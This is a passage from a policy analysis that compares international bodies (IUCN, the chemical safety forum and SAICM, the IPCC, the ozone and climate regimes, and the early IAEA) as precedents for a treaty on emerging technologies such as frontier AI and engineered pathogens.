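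IUCN's most ambitious treaty proposal was the Draft International Covenant on Environment and Development, which would have gathered the general principles of environmental law into one binding treaty. IUCN's environmental lawyers published it in 1995 and revised it several times over the next twenty years, but states never opened negotiations on it. The covenant would have required governments to accept a whole body of law at once, whereas CITES dealt with one kind of trade and had the support of a large importing country. A single treaty on all the emerging technologies would be much more like the covenant than like CITES.

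IUCN has also published advice that no one has to sign, such as the World Conservation Strategy, which it produced in 1980 with UNEP and the campaign group WWF. *Assessing the Impact of the World Conservation Strategy After 45 Years* (Watson, 2026) found that many of the policies and institutions the strategy called for now exist, but that most of its key priorities are at best partly achieved. The clear exception is protected areas, which cover far more of the world than was envisaged in 1980.

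IUCN's members are still interested in treaties, and in October 2025 they voted to develop "concepts and parameters" for an international convention or other legal instrument on soil. Unlike the Forum on Forests, IUCN can then write a draft without anyone's permission.

### Technologies that governments and companies want

The same congress debated synthetic biology, an emerging technology for redesigning living things by engineering their DNA. On 14 October members adopted a policy of judging its uses case by case. The next day they rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. Truthdig's *Conservationists Endorse the Age of Synthetic Biology* reports 88% support for the policy and a one-vote margin against the moratorium.

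Scientists supported both sides, and each side accused the other of being unrepresentative. Revive & Restore, a biotechnology non-profit, blamed the moratorium on a "small group of anti-GMO activists". According to GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), a sponsor of the moratorium accused "a few well-resourced technology developers" of shaping IUCN's agenda. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, acknowledged that the vote has no legal weight in any country. In 2004, IUCN had already passed a resolution for a moratorium on releasing genetically modified organisms, but governments kept approving them.

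The debate does show that a body with NGO voters can argue seriously about a disputed technology and reach a decision. But IUCN admits NGOs only if its council finds that they have a substantial record in conservation, and its volunteers know as much about threatened species as anyone. A technology body would lack this advantage, because much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies that a treaty would regulate. If the new body excluded those companies, its lawyers would have to guess at some technical details, but if it gave them votes, they could help block a draft they disliked.

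Commercial interests alone don't rule out this method, since countries adopted CITES in 1973 even though fur and ivory traders had money at stake. The size of the commercial interests probably matters more than their existence. At the union's 2025 congress, members accepted wording on the need to move away from fossil fuels but rejected Vanuatu's text, which stressed cutting production and mentioned a campaign for a fossil fuel treaty. If conservationists and environment ministries won't endorse that text, an association that includes AI companies would be unlikely to back strict limits on AI.

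The military value of emerging technologies is a bigger obstacle. No government thought its security depended on the trade in leopard skins, so officials could comment on IUCN's drafts without revealing anything sensitive. A draft on military AI would need verification rules, and governments won't tell an association with many NGO members what their weapons can do. Environment ministries also have little say over weapons, so the officials who joined such a body might have no authority to discuss the hardest parts of the draft.

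A technology union could still do useful work on civilian risks, especially where something physical crosses a border. Governments can require permits for synthetic DNA and advanced computer chips and stop shipments, as they can with wildlife. This is harder with software such as AI models, which can be sent across a border as a file.

Drafting also requires few resources compared with negotiating, and nobody can veto it. If a laboratory accident or an AI disaster suddenly made governments willing to talk, a text that dozens of them had already criticised could save years. The union would still need a country to pass a strict law at home and then invite everyone else to a conference, as the United States did for CITES. For frontier AI, that country would ideally be one of the few where companies build it.

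## The chemical safety forum that led to a treaty

The Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety never drafted a treaty, but its expert work contributed to one that governments adopted about seven years after founding the forum. UNEP asked the forum what to do about a dozen long-lasting toxic chemicals, the forum recommended a treaty, and UNEP set up the negotiations. IUCN, by contrast, wrote its own draft of a wildlife treaty and then needed a government to call the negotiating conference. Wilson and Baum did not mention the forum. Their example from this field was the voluntary framework that replaced it, the Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management (SAICM), which has not produced a treaty.

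### A forum with no treaty behind it

The idea for the forum came from an expert meeting that UNEP, the WHO and the International Labour Organization called in London in December 1991. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Chemicals Management* (2003), the Earth Summit's action plan endorsed the idea the following year, and the three agencies convened a conference in Stockholm in April 1994 to carry it out. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Conference on Chemical Safety* reports that 114 countries attended. They founded the forum in five days, and the conference also served as its first session.

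This was the lightest form of the conference route. The terms of reference described the forum as a "non-institutional arrangement", so governments had nothing to ratify and took on no duties towards it. It could only advise and recommend. The WHO offered to house its secretariat.

Only governments could vote in the chemicals forum. UN System-Wide Earthwatch's *Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety* explains that UN agencies, industry, trade unions, scientific bodies and environmental groups took part in the same meetings. The Forum on Forests has much the same voting rule, but non-voting participants had a larger role in the chemicals forum. They had seats on the committee that prepared its sessions and could join its working groups on particular tasks.

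### From UNEP's request to a treaty in force

In May 1995 UNEP's Governing Council, the governments that then ran the programme, asked for an assessment of twelve persistent organic pollutants. These are carbon-based chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living tissue and travel long distances through air and water. The council also asked the forum for recommendations on international action, including any information needed to decide on a treaty.

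The forum's working group first had a consultant summarise the science. In June 1996 experts met in Manila for three days to discuss substitutes and economic effects. Thirty-two countries, seven NGOs and seven intergovernmental organisations then attended an open meeting. UNEP's *Final report of the meeting of the Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety* (1998) reproduces the result, which called for "the expeditious development of a global, legally binding instrument".

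The council gave the negotiating mandate on 7 February 1997. UNEP's *Decisions Adopted by the Governing Council at Its Nineteenth Session* shows that it endorsed the forum's findings and copied many of them almost word for word, including those on transition periods and a separate approach for each type of chemical. The council left out a line providing for stricter national and regional commitments. It told UNEP to work with the WHO to convene an intergovernmental negotiating committee, open to NGOs under the usual UN rules, and wanted a treaty by 2000 if possible. The forum's full membership did not meet until three days later, so a working group had in effect spoken for the whole forum.

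Negotiations opened in Montreal in June 1998. Governments adopted the Stockholm Convention on 22 May 2001, and it entered into force on 17 May 2004, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification. That was just under nine years after UNEP's request, a shorter process than for either CITES or the High Seas Treaty. The study stage was especially short. The forum produced its recommendation in 13 months, while the high seas working group met for nine years.

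The forum deserves only part of the credit for the treaty. In November 1995, when its working group was a few days old, governments at a conference on marine pollution in Washington committed to developing a binding treaty on the same twelve chemicals. Members of the UN's economic commission for Europe, which includes the United States and Canada, also began negotiating a regional agreement in 1996. Since governments already accepted the need for a treaty, the forum's contribution was to give them an agreed account of the problem and a set of terms to start from. The forum also reported to the WHO's assembly, which endorsed the recommendations too.

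The chemical safety forum had another advantage over the Forum on Forests, because it was answering a question from UNEP's council, which could grant the mandate. The council had set the subject and knew what it would have to decide once it received the answer.

### Twelve chemicals that few companies still made

The choice of chemicals made agreement much easier. This is how the forum's working group described them in 1996:

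| Chemicals | Type | Production in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Aldrin, dieldrin, endrin, toxaphene | Pesticides | None |
| Mirex | Pesticide | Apparently none |
| DDT | Pesticide | Continuing, to control insects that carry disease |
| Chlordane, heptachlor | Pesticides | Continuing, to control ants and termites |
| PCBs, hexachlorobenzene | Industrial chemicals | No deliberate manufacture, but both still formed as by-products |
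| Dioxins, furans | Unwanted by-products | Never made on purpose |

Manufacturers had only three products left to defend. The most contentious was DDT, because some poor countries relied on it against malaria. The treaty lets countries keep using it for disease control. Industry had far less reason to fight this treaty than it would have had with one on chemicals in wide commercial use.

The remaining dispute was about money. Many developing countries had old stocks of these chemicals and no safe way to destroy them. In Manila, all the developing countries wanted the report to mention "shared responsibilities" among countries, industry and international organisations, while some other governments preferred to cite the principles agreed in Rio. The working group recorded both positions and still recommended a treaty. The negotiators later required developed countries to help pay, which the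 forest talks never achieved.

A treaty limited to twelve mostly obsolete chemicals would have been of little lasting use. The mandate therefore included the phrase "initially beginning with" the twelve, and required an expert group to write scientific criteria for adding others while negotiators worked on the rest of the text. Klaus Töpfer, then head of UNEP, said in edie's *Experts agree to criteria procedure for adding to global POPs treaty* that this would give the world a defence against "known and emerging toxic threats".

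Under the finished treaty, any party can propose listing a chemical. A committee of government-appointed experts checks whether the chemical persists, accumulates in living things, travels far and does harm. If it meets these criteria, the committee writes a profile of the risks, then studies the possible controls, their costs and the alternatives, and makes a recommendation. The parties decide by consensus or, failing that, by a three-quarters vote. A listing binds each party after a year unless that party opts out, though a party can declare on joining that additions will bind it only if it ratifies them. The parties first used this procedure in 2009, when they added nine chemicals.

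Founders of a technology treaty could copy the approach by starting with a few things that hardly anyone wants to make or sell. Pathogens engineered to spread more easily between people might qualify, although some researchers would defend work on them. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of toxaphene, because the models that cause most concern are also their makers' most valuable products. For AI, criteria based on what a system can do would be more useful than a list of named systems, which would soon be outdated. Even with such criteria, a review that takes several years for each addition would be too slow.

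### SAICM and nanotechnology

In February 2006 an International Conference on Chemicals Management adopted SAICM, a voluntary framework for managing all chemicals from production to disposal. Its goal was to minimise, by 2020, significant harm to health and the environment from producing and using chemicals. UNEP and the WHO jointly led its secretariat. Companies and NGOs took part throughout, and four representatives of non-governmental participants joined the discussions of the conference's steering group. Only governments could vote under the conference's rules of procedure, and its first session took all decisions by consensus.

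The creation of SAICM left the forum without a clear purpose. In 2008 the forum offered to become SAICM's advisory body, but the conference turned it down the next year, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Intergovernmental Forum on Chemical Safety*. The forum has been dormant since. Because it was informal, governments could found it in a week and drop it easily.

Wilson and Baum thought SAICM was a candidate to create a body for a technology treaty because it dealt with "emerging policy issues". In 2009, the SAICM conference's *Resolution II/4 on Emerging policy issues* set out how such issues would reach its agenda. Any participant, including a company or an NGO, could nominate an issue by completing a questionnaire 18 months before a session. The secretariat published the nominations for comment, regional groups could rank them, and a working group proposed a few for the agenda.

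This was an opportunity for campaigners, who have no such right at the General Assembly. But the resolution defined an emerging policy issue as one involving some phase in the life cycle of chemicals. That excludes AI and most of bioengineering, so Wilson and Baum overestimated how far SAICM's mandate could extend. The conference eventually took up eight issues, including lead in paint and electronic waste.

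Nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at very small scales, did fit the definition, since manufactured nanomaterials are chemicals that can behave in new ways because of their size. The forum had already adopted a statement on nanomaterials at its 2008 session in Dakar, which SAICM's *Emerging policy issue update on nanotechnologies and manufactured nanomaterials* (2015) calls the first global initiative on their safety.

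SAICM's resolution followed in 2009. Its 11 paragraphs on nanotechnology encourage governments to help poorer countries manage it, invite joint research, and ask governments and industry to protect health and the environment. None sets an exposure limit or requires companies to test products. In 2012 the conference added 13 nanotechnology activities to its action plan. Its 2015 resolution encouraged participants to cover nanomaterials in national and international rules, as UNITAR's *Nanotechnologies and manufactured nanomaterials* (2018) records. UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, did much of the work with the OECD.

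That work had some practical results. UNITAR wrote a guide to making national nanotechnology policy and ran pilot projects in several countries. After the project in Thailand, the government approved a five-year plan on nanotechnology safety and ethics. The project in Armenia found that the country had no suitable chemicals law to cover nanomaterials and that officials were unaware of the risks. The OECD also finished safety tests on 11 types of nanomaterial in 2013, though it was working on nanotechnology anyway and might well have done the tests without SAICM.

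All of this concerned issues like workplace exposure, labelling and waste. It was useful to regulators with small budgets, but it had little to do with the global catastrophe that worried Wilson and Baum, and it didn't lead towards a treaty. Seven years after the Dakar statement, SAICM was still encouraging governments to regulate nanomaterials. By contrast, in the seven years after governments founded the forum, they went from a first meeting to a finished convention on persistent pollutants.

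### Open participation, voluntary money and industry

Both bodies let industry and NGOs take part, but only governments could vote, so openness alone can't explain why only the forum's work led to a treaty. The forum had a specific request from UNEP, a short list of chemicals, and governments that already wanted to act. SAICM had none of these for nanotechnology, a growing industry with poorly understood risks. When governments decided in 2009 to negotiate a treaty on mercury, they took the mandate from UNEP's Governing Council, although SAICM had existed for three years.

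Openness did help in other ways. It brought in people who knew what companies still produced, what the substitutes cost and what happened to farm workers who used a pesticide, which no foreign ministry knows in full. It also let people outside government start work that governments later took up. The forum called for an end to lead in paint in 2008, and SAICM endorsed a global partnership for that purpose a year later.

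Funding was a constant weakness. Much of what the 2009 resolution requested was "subject to available resources" or depended on participants' voluntary contributions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that arguments over finance threatened to delay the closing of the 2012 conference. A voluntary body can't make anyone pay for the work it requests, and poor countries usually have the least capacity to do that work themselves.

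Governments missed the 2020 goal and took until 30 September 2023 to agree on a replacement. Delegates in Bonn adopted the Global Framework on Chemicals more than 16 hours after their conference was due to end, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–29 September 2023* (2023). The framework is also voluntary and has 28 targets, most of them for 2030. One target is to phase out highly hazardous pesticides in agriculture by 2035 where the risks are unmanaged and safer alternatives exist.

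The framework's first conference, in Geneva in November 2026, opened with a dispute over that target. Governments had not agreed on how to measure progress towards it. *Delegates Clash Over Hazardous Pesticide Metrics At UN Chemicals Summit* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that African governments wanted strict measures, while pesticide manufacturers lobbied for voluntary industry standards. The dispute mattered because indicators are the framework's only formal means of holding governments to their targets. Sassmannshausen reported that pesticides cause more than 400 million acute poisonings a year.

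The conference adopted a first set of indicators. It also launched one programme on national laws and institutions and another on work with industry, and extended a fund for developing countries to 2035, according to The Express Tribune's *Countries agree new ways to achieve safe chemical use* (2026). It left further work on a global alliance against the most hazardous pesticides to its next meeting, in Malta in 2029. Financing was still uncertain, according to Arete News' *Global chemicals pact advances as persistent pollution concerns grow* (2026).

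Companies can influence such talks without having a vote. Where decisions require consensus, they need to convince only one government. Excluding them from the room would not prevent that, since they could still lobby ministers at home. Publishing what each company proposes and letting governments outvote a holdout would be a stronger safeguard. The voting rule is harder to get, because the governments most likely to be outvoted have to accept it first.

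### A science panel without rules

Governments have also founded a body to assess the science. In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which replaced UNEP's Governing Council, called for a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, with a role similar to the climate panel's. A working group was supposed to finish preparing it by the end of 2024 but needed another six months. An intergovernmental meeting in Punta del Este, Uruguay, established the panel on 20 June 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 15–20 June 2025* (2025) described contentious talks over decision-making and the role of NGOs. The meeting deferred the rules of procedure and a conflict-of-interest policy to the panel's first session.

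That session took place in Geneva in February 2026, with more than 700 participants, including representatives of 127 member governments and 232 observer organisations. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 February 2026* (2026), members elected a chair and most of the other officers but settled only 12 of the 50 rules. They could not adopt an agenda, choose a home for the secretariat, set up a trust fund or fix a date for the next session. Some governments wanted states to approve each observer, and two delegations wanted the option of meeting in private.

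Colombia proposed borrowing the Environment Assembly's rules for the rest of the session, and many governments agreed. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, opposed the idea with support from Russia, Brazil and others. Colombia suspended its motion after informal talks failed, although members had accepted in 2025 that they could vote on procedural questions. In October, 145 participants met in Bangkok to work on the text. Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026) still describes the rules as a draft. As of early December, the panel had not resumed its first session.

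In 1994 governments founded a forum and held its first session in the same week. They had less reason to be careful then, because no one knew whether its advice would matter. They have since seen from the Stockholm Convention that an expert finding can lead to a ban, which may be why some now dispute who can attend and how the panel decides. Governments are likely to be at least as wary of a body that studies frontier AI or engineered pathogens. Its founders could avoid a similar deadlock by including interim rules in the founding text that apply until members agree on their own.

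## The climate panel and the separate committee that wrote the climate convention

According to Wilson and Baum, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) "helped spark today's climate change treaties". The panel is a close precedent for the body they wanted, because for two years governments used it both to assess the science and to work on the contents of a treaty. But governments then chose a new committee under the General Assembly to write the treaty, and the panel went back to assessing the science.

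### Why governments wanted their own panel

In 1985 an international group of scientists met in Villach, Austria, and agreed that the coming decades would probably bring more warming than humans had ever experienced. Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had just helped governments agree on a framework convention for the ozone layer and wanted one for the climate too. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, reconstructed the events that followed, partly from interviews with the people involved.

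In July 1986, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and an international council of scientific unions set up an advisory group of six experts. The group did not have to report to any government. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist in the group, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle".

Tolba had also written to the US Secretary of State asking for action, and American agencies could not agree on how to respond. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to help settle the science first. All of them could accept an assessment run by governments, so the United States proposed one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC*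 adds that the Reagan administration feared further strong statements from independent scientists.

WMO's executive council approved the idea of a climate panel in June 1987, and UNEP's governing body welcomed it soon afterwards. No state had to ratify anything. The panel first met in November 1988, elected Bolin as chairman and set up three working groups, on science (chaired by Britain), impacts (the Soviet Union) and responses (the United States). States can leave the panel as easily as they join, and President Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 includes it.

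Part of the American motive was to gain time, much as Dimitrov suspected of the governments that founded the Forum on Forests. Any delay was short, since governments adopted a climate convention three and a half years after the panel's first session.

### How the panel writes and approves a report

The panel's members are states, but scientists write its reports, mostly from published research. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) set out the main steps:

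1. Experts meet to draft an outline, and governments decide whether to go ahead with the report and agree on its scope and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected officers of each working group choose from these lists and can add other experts known for their publications.
3. Outside experts review the first draft. Experts and governments then review the second.
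4. Governments approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the full report as a whole, without debating each line.

The cover of a full report must therefore state that governments accepted it but did not approve it "in detail". The working group is supposed to consult the lead authors so that the summary matches the chapters. Authors may also change a chapter after governments accept it, if needed to make it consistent with the summary.

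The panel's reports go through far more reviewers than a scientific journal uses. According to Agrawala, about 700 experts from 58 countries reviewed one volume of the 1995 assessment. The procedure was looser at first, and the working group on responses had no peer review requirement for the 1990 report.

Approving the summary is openly political. Low-lying island states want stronger warnings, oil exporters want more emphasis on uncertainty, and any of them can delay the text because it needs consensus. The 1990 session in Sundsvall, Sweden, ended a day late, at four in the morning, and a British diplomat recalled delegates gathering on the podium to shout at each other. Approving one summary in 2022 took two weeks (Bose and Bomzan, 2022, *IPCC report warns of increased losses and damages with more global warming*). According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final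 Text*, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened the summary of the panel's latest overall report.

### The General Assembly takes over the treaty

In September 1988, two months before the panel first met, Malta asked the UN General Assembly to take up climate change. On 6 December the Assembly adopted the resolution *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988), which endorsed the panel's creation and asked the heads of WMO and UNEP to use the panel to review "elements for inclusion in a possible future international convention on climate". The working group on responses took on that job. In October 1989 WMO and UNEP added a small task force on a convention, which included three experts from the working group. Tolba hoped to keep the talks technical and out of the Assembly, as he had done for ozone.

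Many developing countries did not trust this arrangement. Only 14 countries from outside the OECD had attended the panel's first session, and by August 1990 the number had risen only to 48. In a December 1989 resolution, the Assembly expressed concern about developing countries' limited participation and called the UN system, through the Assembly itself, "the appropriate forum for concerted political action on global environmental problems".

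The dispute was about development as well as attendance. Limits on emissions could affect how much energy poor countries used and how fast they developed, so their governments did not see a climate treaty as a technical matter. Boisson de Chazournes writes in *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that developing countries felt the panel's scientific focus left out their concerns and rejected a negotiating committee under WMO and UNEP. Brazil and Mexico were especially suspicious, according to Agrawala, although many African governments supported the panel. The United States eventually backed the move to the Assembly as well.

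The panel completed its first assessment in August 1990. IPCC's *Timeline* (2024) records that the UN General Assembly noted the findings and decided to start negotiations. The Assembly did this in resolution 45/212, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990), adopted without a vote on 21 December. The resolution created an intergovernmental negotiating committee open to every UN member, with a fund to help poor countries attend. WMO and UNEP would supply staff. NGOs could contribute but would not have "any negotiating role". The Assembly wanted the treaty finished before the Earth Summit in June 1992.

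The committee met four times in 1991, first in Washington in February and then in Geneva, Nairobi and Geneva again. It held its fifth session in New York in two parts and adopted the text on 9 May 1992. By the time the Rio summit closed on 14 June, 154 states and the European Community had signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The convention entered into force on 21 March 1994, less than five and a half years after the panel first met. The chemicals treaty, which had a narrower subject, took almost nine years from UNEP's first request.

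IISD's *Global Climate Change Governance* attributes the convention's quick adoption partly to "intentionally ambiguous wording" and the absence of legally binding targets for cutting emissions. The European Community, Japan and most other countries wanted a target of returning carbon dioxide emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. The United States opposed the target, so it became voluntary, according to the United Nations University.

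Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the panel. Agrawala treats him as a disinterested witness, but Ripert had chaired the panel's committee on developing countries. The leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies had already called for a framework convention in July 1989, a year before the panel reported. Ripert's narrower claims are more convincing. He said that taking part in the panel had taught many officials about climate change and made them more ready to negotiate, and that the panel's early work on treaty elements saved the negotiating committee from starting from scratch.

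### The argument over separating science from negotiation

The usual argument for separating the panel from the treaty committee is that it protects the scientists' credibility. Participants at a 1987 workshop in Bellagio, Italy, proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that there was little evidence for such a general threshold, and that scientists are not qualified to judge how much warming people should tolerate, because that is a question of values. The panel's summaries, by contrast, are supposed to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", which gives a government that dislikes a treaty one less reason to dismiss the science.

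The panel has had trouble even with the value judgments that remain. In July 1995 governments refused to approve a report from its third working group, in which the authors valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. A dispute like that would do much more damage if the same people were also drafting the treaty.

Separating the two bodies also gives governments control over what they agree to. Every state could join the negotiating committee and argue about its own duties there, whereas the panel's experts had no authority to accept obligations for anyone.

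In its early years, the panel also hosted policy discussions, because governments had nowhere else to hold them. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a book about the panel, argues that the working group on responses acted as a "buffer" in this period. Holding the discussions in one group may have kept them away from the scientists in the other two. So a single body can probably do some early work on a treaty if it keeps that work apart from the science.

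The main practical objection to this arrangement is delay. In 1994 Raúl Estrada Oyuela, Ripert's successor, complained that the panel had a kind of "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome" because it had encouraged the idea of a convention, then said it was too busy to support the result. The panel had postponed a workshop on the convention's objectives from April to October, although his committee needed the results in August. Officials from the two bodies had begun meeting regularly the previous November. The panel later introduced short technical papers, which took about six months and didn't need line-by-line approval because they drew on reports that governments had already accepted.

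A deeper objection is that the panel's findings don't oblige anyone to act. Under the Stockholm Convention, an expert committee can recommend banning a chemical, and the parties then have to decide whether to do so. The climate panel can report that warming is worse than it had thought without the parties having to decide anything in response. One useful exception is the set of methods the panel and the OECD developed for measuring national emissions, which developed countries use for the reports they owe under the climate convention.

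Governments also kept control over the panel's scientific summaries after they moved the negotiations to a separate committee. Agrawala suggested in 1997 that a large majority, instead of full consensus, should be enough to approve a summary, since governments now had another place to argue about policy. This seems sensible, and it would stop one or two countries from weakening the conclusions. But he doubted that governments would give up line-by-line approval once they were used to it.

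On balance, it was probably right to separate the climate panel from the committee that wrote the convention. This raises a difficulty for Wilson and Baum's plan to have one body study the risks first and draft a treaty later. The climate panel had started to move from study to drafting when governments stopped it, and a technology body that tried the same thing would probably meet the same resistance from countries with few experts on it. The technology body could still prepare possible treaty elements for a separate committee, as the panel did.

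The panel's timetable would be harder to copy. Writing teams typically need 18 months to two years, and a report on frontier AI would be out of date by then. The six-month papers are a better model for fast-moving technologies and for the UN's AI panel, which borrows from the climate panel's design.

### Why the ozone protocol came faster

The climate convention is a typical framework. It aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but does not specify that level. It sets up a regular conference of the parties, a secretariat, two advisory bodies and a way to channel money to poorer countries. All parties must compile inventories of their emissions. The conference reviews whether the commitments are adequate and can open talks on a protocol.

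*Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), an article in the WHO's journal, explains that dividing the obligations into "smaller, more manageable pieces" should help states reach the overall goal. The risk is that governments sign the easy piece and then stop. Governments had used this method for ozone before they used it for climate, and the two processes moved at very different speeds.

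| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention adopted | Vienna, March 1985 | New York, May 1992 |
| First protocol adopted | Montreal, September 1987 | Kyoto, December 1997 |
| Time between them | 2 years 6 months | 5 years 7 months |

The climate parties started on a protocol at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, because they already knew the convention's commitments were too weak. The Kyoto Protocol then took until February 2005 to enter into force. Its emission limits applied only to developed countries, and the United States stayed out. *International Cooperation*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, calls the outcome "wholly insufficient". By contrast, two years after the Montreal Protocol, governments were already working towards phasing out the main ozone-depleting chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in developed countries by 2000, according to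 the *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change*.

Better science does not explain the difference. Agrawala thinks the evidence on climate in 1985 was probably at least as strong as the evidence on ozone when governments adopted the Vienna convention. The early ozone assessments were also informal, with little government involvement and no procedures like the IPCC's.

Agreement was easier to reach on ozone than on climate, mainly because CFCs mattered much less to the economy than fossil fuels and land use. A group of influential governments already wanted an ozone convention when the negotiations began. By the time of the protocol, the United States and most other OECD countries strongly supported it, and Japan, Russia and the main industry groups had stopped opposing it. On climate, the United States resisted binding limits, under pressure from a powerful fossil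 fuel lobby.

The success on ozone may have made the climate talks harder. Tolba had alienated several Latin American governments during the ozone negotiations, and American officials did not want him to have as much control again. Governments had also seen the ozone framework convention lead to binding controls within three years, so they had good reason to watch the climate convention closely from the start.

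Frontier AI is more like fossil fuels than CFCs in this respect, so governments might well sign a framework convention on AI and then resist any protocol with real limits. Engineered pathogens could be more like CFCs. That is a reason to give each technology its own protocol, so that governments can agree on pathogens without waiting for an agreement on AI.

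## The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded by a conference before the main treaty existed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear plants to check that countries aren't using them to make weapons. Governments founded it at a conference in 1956, and its statute is a treaty, which gives it a firmer legal basis than the climate panel or the Forum on Forests. But most of its inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which governments negotiated in a different forum. The agency has also had to respond to a nuclear disaster, so its history is a test of Wilson and Baum's idea that a catastrophe might create the political will for a treaty.

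### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create an Atomic Energy Commission. Its members were the 11 states on the Security Council and Canada. The Assembly asked the commission for proposals to keep atomic energy peaceful and eliminate atomic weapons.

American officials and scientists had concluded that inspectors could not adequately police nuclear industries under national control. They thought an international body should run the dangerous parts itself. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of this idea on 14 June. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority with these powers:

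- It would control the world's uranium and thorium, and manage every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know more than any government trying to cheat.
- It would license less dangerous work, such as running research reactors, which countries and their citizens could still do.
- No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

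The Carnegie Endowment (2005) lists all uranium mining, processing, conversion and enrichment among the activities the authority would have owned and controlled. This would have made inspection simpler, because only the authority could lawfully have run such a plant, and inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have had to work out what it was for.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with the opposite sequence. He wanted a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required all existing bombs to be destroyed within three months of its entry into force, with controls discussed only after that. Baruch had offered to give up American bombs only after the controls were working. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have disarmed the United States before anyone could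 check what the Soviet Union was building.

The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the commission reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The talks went on for more than 200 meetings before the commission declared an impasse in 1948.

A better plan would probably have failed too. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any sign of changing its position in the six months after Baruch's speech. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up and had known that Truman would not give up his weapons either.

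The two sides did move slightly closer on the question of inspection. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed international reporting and inspection of national nuclear programmes. Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's own history, compares the proposal to the system that most countries accepted two decades later. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal as inadequate.

### From a speech to a statute

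By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, so it was too late for an international monopoly. On 8 December President Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan to the General Assembly in his Atoms for Peace speech. The nuclear powers would donate uranium and other material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses such as generating electricity. The agency would check only the material it handled. Eisenhower hoped the donations would gradually shrink the American and Soviet arsenals.

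Soviet officials were dismissive at first. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, objected that the plan would spread bomb-grade material around the world. The American diplomat Gerard Smith later recalled having to explain to his own Secretary of State that Molotov understood the technology better.

The United States decided to go ahead with or without the Soviet Union. In early 1955 it began drafting a statute with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. The last five produced uranium, though several of them had little nuclear industry. The eight planned to found the agency first and invite everyone else later. In July the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks, perhaps partly because the agency was going to exist anyway. Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined as well, and in early 1956 the twelve countries settled nearly all the final text in about eight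 weeks.

The conference opened at UN headquarters in September 1956. The UN provided the building and staff, but the attending states controlled the meeting. Amendments needed a two-thirds majority, so the draft survived almost intact. On 23 October, 81 countries adopted the statute, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, after 26 states had ratified it. The whole process took less than four years. In *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Bechhoefer (1959) wrote that the most significant thing about the negotiations was "that they succeeded".

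Having a small group write the draft, and then making it hard to amend, was much faster than the forest talks, where every government could argue over every line. But it gave the other governments at the conference little influence. They probably accepted this because joining gave a state only one legal duty, to pay its share of the agency's expenses.

### Technology in exchange for inspection

The founders offered countries help with atomic energy if they accepted safeguards, the nuclear field's term for verification that material stays in peaceful use. Under Article II of the IAEA's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1974), a later printing of the 1956 text, the agency promotes atomic energy for "peace, health and prosperity" and must ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. A country that asked the agency for a reactor or fuel therefore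 had to let inspectors in, while a country that asked for nothing did not.

India saw this as unfair. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, pointed out that countries with their own uranium and a weapons programme would never need the agency's help, so inspectors would visit only the poorer ones. He objected most strongly to letting the agency take custody of plutonium that a country's reactors had produced. Goldschmidt (2006), who was the French delegate, describes in *When the IAEA was born* how the dispute nearly wrecked the conference in its last days. He and his Swiss colleague proposed that a country could keep the plutonium it needed for research and for reactors it already had or was building. The Americans took a weekend to consult Washington, and they and the Indians accepted.

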